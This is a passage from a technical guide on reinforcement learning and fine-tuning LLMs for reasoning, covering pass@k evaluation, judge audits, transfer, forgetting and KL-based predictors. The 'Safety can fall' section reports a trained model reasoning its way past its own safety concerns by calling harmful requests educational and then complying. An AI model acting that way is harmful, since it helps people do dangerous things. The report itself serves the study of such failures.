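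They also explain why rewarding answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's traces are sound, and that sound traces reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 10%. The mean reward is 0.26. Under GRPO, a sound trace then gets an average advantage of +1.46 and an unsound one −0.36, so training favours sound reasoning even though nobody checks the steps. This argument applies to problems the model sometimes solves, and doesn't imply that training lets it solve problems it couldn't solve before.

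The result on CoT-Pass@k depends on the judge, and a later audit found the judge unreliable. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, altered 720 correct solutions in known ways and showed them to three judges, including the one Wen and colleagues had used. The table gives the percentage of solutions each judge approved.

| Solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Original judge |
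|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One number changed midway, final answer right | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Only the final answer changed | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| The same wrong answer throughout | 25 | 54 | 62 |

None of the judges reacted to a wrong number in the middle of a solution. Two of them mainly checked whether the reasoning agreed with the final answer, and the original judge approved most wrong answers. The measure also adds little to ordinary pass@k on current models. At k = 64, the two differed by 19.7 points on average for Qwen2.5 models but by only 4.1 points for newer ones.

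The audit weakens the case for CoT-Pass@k, but it doesn't prove that the base models reasoned soundly. One of the newer judges rejected 38% of the solutions from Qwen2.5 models that had reached the right answer, so something in those solutions led it to reject them. A single altered number is also harder to spot than an argument that makes no sense.

### Training that reaches new problems

Another reply is that most training runs are too short and too narrow for the model to discover anything. NVIDIA's researchers tested this with prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL). According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), ProRL widened the model's range on two-dimensional puzzles made of letters, where the starting model did poorly. Wen and colleagues note that the ProRL team also acknowledged losses in pass@k. NVIDIA presents performance plateaus as a problem that remained after ProRL.

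As Matsutani and colleagues point out, ProRL started from a model distilled from R1, so SFT had already supplied many new solutions. ProRL is therefore evidence about what long training can add after distillation, and weaker evidence about what it can add to an ordinary base model. The last row of Matsutani and colleagues' table shows the model ProRL produced. Its variety of correct solutions held steady on AIME 2024 but halved on AIME 2025.

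*RL Grokking Recipe* offers a cleaner test, using synthetic problems designed to require strategies the model had not learned. After reinforcement learning in stages, the model learned to solve one family of these problems with a pass rate of 100%. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities in principle. Ordinary mathematics problems have less in common with one another, so a new method may help with fewer of them.

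In June 2026, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported gains at large k on standard mathematics tests. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Draw up to 256 answers to each training problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs.
2. Fine-tune the model on a teacher's traces for 20 to 43 problems that it solves only rarely or not at all.
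3. Run GRPO on a range of problems that is hard but still contains enough successes to learn from.

They ran three rounds on each of five models. The table gives pass@256 averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
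| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |

The curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the starting models never solved 538 problems in 256 attempts. The trained models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 problems that the starting models had solved.

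The gain can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone, because the teacher's traces supplied solutions to some of the hardest training problems. A control with the same traces and no curriculum would help separate their effects. Some of the 226 newly solved problems might also have been solved by sampling the starting model again, since a model that fails a problem 256 times could still have a true success rate as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the published scores imply 53 unsolved problems at the start, but the study reports 86.

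The low starting scores are a bigger concern. The DeepSeek model in the last row scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt, whereas DeepSeek's much smaller 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model scored 28.9% in the company's own tests. A length limit that cut off long traces could explain this. If so, training may have helped partly by teaching the models to finish within the limit. The study provides good evidence that a few well-placed traces can improve the results of reinforcement learning, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

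### Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

A model can also improve at a task without using the reasoning it writes. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that programs can generate and grade. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with rewards for right answers and measured two things before and after training.

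The first, causal importance, measures how much the answer depends on the trace. The researchers cut the trace off after each token, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full trace. The score is the average difference over all the cuts, so it is close to zero if the model is already sure of its answer before the trace begins.

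The second measurement, sufficiency, shows whether another model could get the answer from the trace. The researchers deleted the answer from the trace and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. A trace scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer, and 0 otherwise.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. The researchers then trained separate models to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, these models were about 5 points more accurate on average than the ones trained to reason. On the other tasks, the models trained to reason were 18 points more accurate. So on some tasks the model had learned to produce right answers that depended little on its trace.

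Useful reasoning can still score low for causal importance. If the model finds the answer halfway through a trace and spends the rest checking it, the trace scores lower than one in which it finds the answer at the end. The main experiment also used a small model with no earlier training in long reasoning, and many of the tasks were simple enough to answer directly. The control without reasoning is more convincing evidence because it doesn't rely on either score.

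SFT beforehand made a large difference. For eight tasks on which both scores were near zero, the researchers fine-tuned the model on explanations from OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the final answers, before they ran reinforcement learning. The approximate scores at the end were:

| Expert traces used in SFT | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
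| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without SFT and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets of traces. A few dozen examples were therefore enough to change whether the model used its reasoning. A developer without expert traces can add either score to the reward instead. In the experiments, this improved both measures and kept accuracy about the same, but it didn't reliably help on tasks the model could hardly solve initially.

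### A checklist for a claimed gain

These checks apply to any report that a training method has improved reasoning:

1. Count the training runs. Averaging many answers per problem doesn't show how much the result would change if the developer trained the model again with a different random seed. A lead of a point or two needs several trained copies of each model to support it.

2. Count the test problems. On a 30-problem AIME test, one problem is worth 3.3 points, and the choice of problems alone can give a standard error of up to 9 points. With 500 problems the figure is about 2. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports results over 32 runs, yet at pass@16 on AIME 2024 its full method scored 2.9 points below a simplified version, a difference of less than one problem. More answers don't make up for too few problems. Taşaltı and colleagues handle this by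 resampling the problems to calculate their confidence intervals.

3. Compare the date of the test with the date of the model. AIME problems appear in public collections within days of the exam, and a base model may recall a leaked solution after a few attempts. That would raise its pass@k and hide a real gain from training. A test written after the model's release is much safer.

4. Check the length limit and how many traces reach it. Taşaltı and colleagues gave two Qwen3.5 models 16,384 tokens per answer on AIME 2026, and 84–90% of the traces ran out of room. Raising the limit to 65,536 tokens lifted pass@1 from 10.5% and 16.2% to 75.4% and 84.5%, and pass@64 from 40.0% to 96.7%, with no training at all. Two models should have the same limit, but even an equal limit favours the one that writes less if it cuts off many traces.

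5. Look at how the researchers trained the baseline. It should have its own tuned learning rate, a suitable prompt and enough training, and its score should match what other teams get from the same method. The SFT baselines weakened by software faults show how easily a new method can appear to win.

6. Ask for the whole pass@k curve, with the starting model on the same graph. A comparison between trained models, like the one in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning*, can show which method did better but not whether any of them widened the original range. The curve should run from k = 1 to a few hundred, at a temperature that suits each model. If answers are easy to guess, someone should also read a sample of the traces behind the rarest successes.

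## Checking other tasks and earlier abilities

Training a model on mathematics may also improve it at other tasks, such as programming or science, which is called transfer. It may also make the model worse at things it could already do, such as following instructions or refusing dangerous requests, which is called forgetting. Lambert treats the two as complementary questions, but comparisons of SFT and reinforcement learning often conflate them. A model can show both at once, so a developer has to test for each.

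### The claim that SFT memorizes and reinforcement learning generalizes

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks whose rules can change. In a card game, the model had to combine four card values into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street navigation task, the model gave compass directions during training and had to give relative directions such as "left" or "slightly right" in the test. The prompt always included the current rule.

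All runs started from the same model, which had already had some SFT. Each run then continued with either more SFT or PPO, using equal compute. The table gives accuracy under the rule not used in training, as the percentage of card games solved or of navigation steps taken correctly.

| Task | Before | More SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
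| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Most of the contrast between PPO and SFT comes from the collapse under SFT, since PPO gained only 3 or 4 points in the card game. The model that fell from 80.8% to 1.3% probably learned to answer with compass points whatever the prompt says, rather than losing its ability to navigate. PPO's gains were larger when only the scenery changed. After the model was trained on routes in New York, its score on routes in other cities rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with PPO and fell to 11.1% with SFT.

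During PPO, the model could also revise its answer after feedback from the verifier. In the text card game under the new rule, it gained 6.0 points with ten rounds of feedback but 0.5 with one. Without SFT beforehand, every PPO run failed because the model's rambling answers earned no usable reward. When SFT had gone much too far, PPO could not restore performance under the new rule.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found a similar pattern in more than 20 published reasoning models. Those trained with reinforcement learning usually also did better outside mathematics, while those trained with SFT often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning. These models differ in many ways, so the researchers also trained Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of mathematics problems, once with SFT on correct traces from Qwen3-32B and once with GRPO.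 Each figure below is an average over four benchmarks.

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| SFT | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| GRPO | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper reports 60.0 for GRPO on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.) SFT did transfer to other reasoning tasks. The damage is in the last column, and some of it looks like a formatting problem. HaluEval, one of that column's four tests, requires a yes-or-no answer, so guessing should score about 50%. The SFT model scored 2.3% and the untrained model 35.7%, which suggests that the grading program could not parse many of their answers.

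Huan and colleagues also summarize transfer in an index, which divides the relative gain on other tasks by the relative gain in mathematics. The index becomes very large when the gain in mathematics is small. A second SFT model, trained on answers without long reasoning, improved by less than 5 points in mathematics, and its index for other reasoning tasks was 742%, compared with 69% for the first SFT model. The two models' raw scores on those tasks were about the same, so the raw scores are a better guide.

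### Scores that dip and then recover

In April 2026, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argued that some of these failures come from stopping SFT too early. They trained the same base model on 20,480 mathematics problems, each with one correct trace from Qwen3-32B. After one pass, they saw much the same pattern as Huan and colleagues, with large gains in mathematics and a loss in following instructions. They then trained for eight passes, or 640 updates, and repeated the run with three random seeds:

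| Updates | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | Average tokens per GPQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 80 (one pass) | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 320 | 61.3 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 640 | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

The lowest scores outside mathematics came a quarter of the way through the first pass, when answers were longest. Many of those answers probably hit the 32,768-token limit before they were finished. As training went on, answers got shorter and accuracy rose. The IFEval score was still 6 points below its starting value after one pass but above it after four.

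Extra passes could help because the model trains on more text or because it trains on the same text again. To separate the two, the researchers compared runs that processed the same number of examples in 640 updates. Eight passes over 2,500 examples reached 61.7% on AIME 2024 and 59.9% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 48.0% and 46.8% for one pass over 20,000 examples. Repetition did better on almost every benchmark, though the single pass did slightly better on HaluEval. Variety also helps, since eight passes over all 20,000 examples scored even higher, but that run processed eight times as much text.

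Too much training can also do harm. Sixteen passes did no harm when the learning rate declined. With a constant rate, some scores fell late in training. When the researchers also doubled that rate, even mathematics scores fell, and answers grew longer again.

Not every model recovered fully. Granite-4.1-8B-Base fell from 55.2% to 26.5% on IFEval and had recovered only to 42.3% by the end of training. InternLM2.5-20B also finished about 4 points below its starting score. Instruction-following is therefore worth checking separately, even when science and code scores have recovered.

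Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same questions for the same number of updates. The GRPO model scored 19.7% on AIME 2024 and 51.2% on GPQA Diamond, far below SFT, while neither method was clearly better on general abilities. This isn't good evidence that SFT transfers better, because the GRPO run was probably weak. Huan and colleagues' GRPO run took the same base model to 55.7% on AIME 2024. Ren and colleagues also caution that total compute differed and that GRPO is sensitive to reward design.

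### Which traces transfer, and to which models

The training data mattered as much as the number of passes. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base for eight passes on four sets of about 20,000 examples:

| Training data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Long mathematics traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
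| The same traces with the thinking removed | 17.0 | 40.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| Human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0 | 20.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| Long traces for Countdown, the number puzzle | 41.7 | 43.8 | 65.4 | 61.3 |

The Countdown result is the most informative because the puzzle needs only basic arithmetic, yet training on its traces raised AIME scores by 27 points and also helped with code. The researchers conclude that the model learned procedures such as backtracking and checking, which are useful in many fields. Training on the human solutions made the model worse at nearly everything, even though they answered the same questions as the mathematics traces. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the solutions' quality, since many skip steps. But the solutions were also written by people, and training on text unlike the model's own may do harm too.

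Smaller models gained less from the long traces. Qwen3-1.7B-Base fell from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH-500 and from 14.3% to 9.4% on GPQA Diamond, while its average GPQA answer grew from 3,800 tokens to 28,200. In one example, it found the right candidates early, then repeated the same check dozens of times until it ran out of tokens. It learned to write long answers like those in the traces but not to reason like them, although it improved by about 12 points on MMLU-Pro. Small models can still learn from long traces, since DeepSeek's distilled model of similar size did well on AIME 2024, though it used a much larger dataset and a different base model.

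### Safety can fall while reasoning improves

The long traces also made the 14-billion-parameter model much more willing to help with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues gave it 300 such requests from a benchmark called HEx-PHI and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers:

| Training data | Fully complied | Reasoned its way past a concern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| Mathematics without the thinking | 23.3% | 31.0% |
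| Mathematics with the thinking | 53.7% | 67.3% |

The two training sets had the same questions and final solutions, so the thinking text accounts for most of the change. The last column comes from a search for set phrases. Typically, the model noted a danger in its reasoning, described the request as educational, and then answered it. Ren and colleagues suggest that long traces teach a model to keep looking for ways around obstacles, and that it then treats refusal as another obstacle.

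Across versions saved during the long-trace run, compliance and this kind of reasoning rose together, with a correlation of 0.98. That doesn't prove that one caused the other. After training without the thinking, such reasoning was five times as common as in the base model, but compliance rose by only 3 points.

### "RL's Razor": forgetting and distance from the starting model

Ren and colleagues used models that had only been pre-trained, to study newly acquired abilities. Forgetting is a bigger concern for a model that has already been post-trained, and two studies from 2025 started with such models.

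Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including IFEval and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, using either SFT or GRPO without a KL penalty, and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. GRPO improved performance on the new task while hardly changing the old scores, whereas SFT's gains came with substantial losses, especially when the new task was mathematics. The researchers found the same contrast in a robot-control model, which they trained to pick up a can and tested on whether it could still open and close drawers.

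They then looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best one was the forward KL from the starting model π₀ to the trained model π, averaged over prompts from the new task:

average of KL(π₀ ‖ π) over new-task prompts

To test this thoroughly, they used a small network that had learned to label pictures of digits and clothing. They retrained it to tell even digits from odd, accepting any even label for an even digit, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on the KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34–58%. The small weight changes that Nikolich and colleagues found with online GRPO are therefore not good evidence of retention by themselves. In the language models, KL accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

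The even-digit task also shows why methods with the same accuracy can differ in KL. Suppose that, when shown an even digit, the starting network outputs an even label 80% of the time, including the label 0 10% of the time. The nearest perfectly accurate network keeps the even labels in their original proportions. Its reverse KL from the starting network is log(1/0.8), or 0.22. SFT on data that labels every even digit 0 also aims at perfect accuracy, but its target has a reverse KL of log(1/0.1), or 2.30.

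Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training ends at the accurate policy nearest the starting one, a principle they call RL's Razor. Neural networks don't meet these conditions exactly, and the proof uses reverse KL although forward KL predicted forgetting better. Their experiments support the principle more directly. SFT on labels computed to be closest to the starting network's own caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities. The choice of target text therefore seems to matter more than the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning.

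GRPO samples answers from the current model and makes wrong answers less likely. A further test on the chemistry questions separated these two features and found that sampling from the current model was the important one for retaining earlier abilities. A method that trained only on correct answers sampled from the current model retained those abilities about as well as GRPO, while an offline method that learned from wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

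However, the SFT runs made only one or two passes over the data. The mathematics task used long traces from R1 and showed the sharpest losses, which is consistent with training having stopped during the dip that Ren and colleagues later described. Comparing these results with longer SFT runs would show how much of the gap is temporary.

### "Retaining by Doing": the part played by fresh data

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models. They trained each model to follow instructions (IFEval), answer knowledge questions (MMLU) or solve Countdown. They averaged the change in accuracy over the tasks the model had not been trained on, plus MATH and two safety tests. The table shows results for the two larger models, with SFT on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. A negative loss means accuracy improved slightly.

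| Model and task | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on the task | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

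SFT taught instruction-following better than GRPO did, but it harmed other abilities more, whichever task the model was trained on. In one extreme case, SFT on Countdown reduced the Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary conversation, from 41.6% to 0.0%, while after GRPO it was 42.0%.

The researchers then removed parts of GRPO to see which one protected the old abilities. Dropping the KL penalty made little difference, except when the Llama models were trained on IFEval. Replacing GRPO's advantages with the plain reward made learning much worse (Llama gained 7.5 points on Countdown instead of 60.4) but caused hardly any forgetting. This left the on-policy data as the likely reason that GRPO preserved the old abilities.

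Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. In a simulation with simple distributions, the model began to forget when the new task was different enough from anything it already did.

### Later tests of the KL rule

Both studies support training on fresh samples, but the rule that KL predicts forgetting has held up less well when tested by other researchers. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 across their smaller models (an R² of about 0.27), and much of it came from the difference between GRPO and the SFT methods. KL values from different tasks were not comparable. GRPO on Countdown produced a KL of 34.9 in the small Qwen model and lowered its performance on other tasks by 0.9 points, whereas SFT on the model's own answers to MMLU produced a KL of only 3.0 and lowered it by 14.0 points.

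*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (February 2026) tested the rule on models that were learning new facts. Higher KL went with more forgetting on one dataset, but the relation was often reversed on another. Each correlation used only six trained models, so neither result is firm. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined the internal circuits of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as it learned to answer science questions. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the circuits behind older abilities than SFT did, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

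There is also a theoretical reason to be careful. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a bound on how much the average reward on an old task can change:

change ≤ B · √(H · D / 2)

B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum length in tokens, and D is the average KL per token on prompts from the old task. The KL penalty in GRPO and the KL measurement in *RL's Razor* both use prompts from the new task, and a small KL on those prompts guarantees nothing about the old task. The bound is also loose. With rewards from 0 to 1 and a D of 0.0001, it allows a fall of 22 percentage points for 1,000-token answers and 71 for 10,000-token answers. KL on new prompts is a useful warning sign within one project, but it can't replace tests of the old abilities.

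### What to measure before and after training

A developer should test the starting model on the target task, other kinds of reasoning, tasks that need little reasoning, and harmful requests. The developer should then run the same tests, with the same prompts and length limit, on several saved versions of the trained model. Each time, the developer should record accuracy, answer length, the share of answers that hit the limit, and the share that the grading program could not read.

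A model can forget some of what it learned while its average score stays steady. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) distinguishes forgetting from backward transfer, in which new training improves performance on past tasks. If training fixes 40 answers on a 500-question test and breaks 40 others, the score stays the same. Counting newly right and newly wrong answers separately shows both changes. Some answers will change by chance, so running the starting model twice and counting the differences gives a baseline.

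When scores fall, these signs help to tell a temporary dip from lasting damage:

| Measurement | Probably recoverable | Probably lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Rose sharply and is now falling | Stays near the limit, or rises again late in training |
| Score on the target task | Still rising | Falling along with the others |
| Wrong answers on old tasks | Mostly unfinished or unreadable | Finished, readable and wrong |
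| One or two further passes | Old scores start to return | Old scores stay flat or keep falling |
| A clearer prompt, or brief retraining on the old task | Restores the ability | Has little effect |

No single sign in the table is decisive. The first two rows are based on what Ren and colleagues saw in their runs, and the next two are inferences from the dip. The last row is based on earlier work that Chen and colleagues cite, in which a careful prompt or a little retraining restored abilities that had seemed lost.

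### Remedies with evidence behind them

The remedy for under-training is more passes with a declining learning rate. The best-supported remedy for forgetting is fresher data. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers for its training data at every pass, SFT caused less forgetting and matched or beat ordinary SFT on the target task with two Qwen models. SFT on traces saved from a GRPO run also worked, though it caused slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting, but the model then fell short on the target task even after ten passes.

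A team that has to use outside traces can mix in text that resembles the model's earlier training data, a method called replay. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined replay with a KL penalty on models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. With a weak penalty (β = 0.001), the models learned the new task as well as with standard fine-tuning and forgot less than a seventh as much. A penalty ten times as strong nearly eliminated forgetting but slightly weakened learning. Zhang and colleagues instead give less weight to tokens that are foreign to the model, or rewrite the traces in the model's own style. On-policy distillation from an earlier version of the model can restore some lost abilities afterwards, as it did for Thinking Machines' model after training on company documents.
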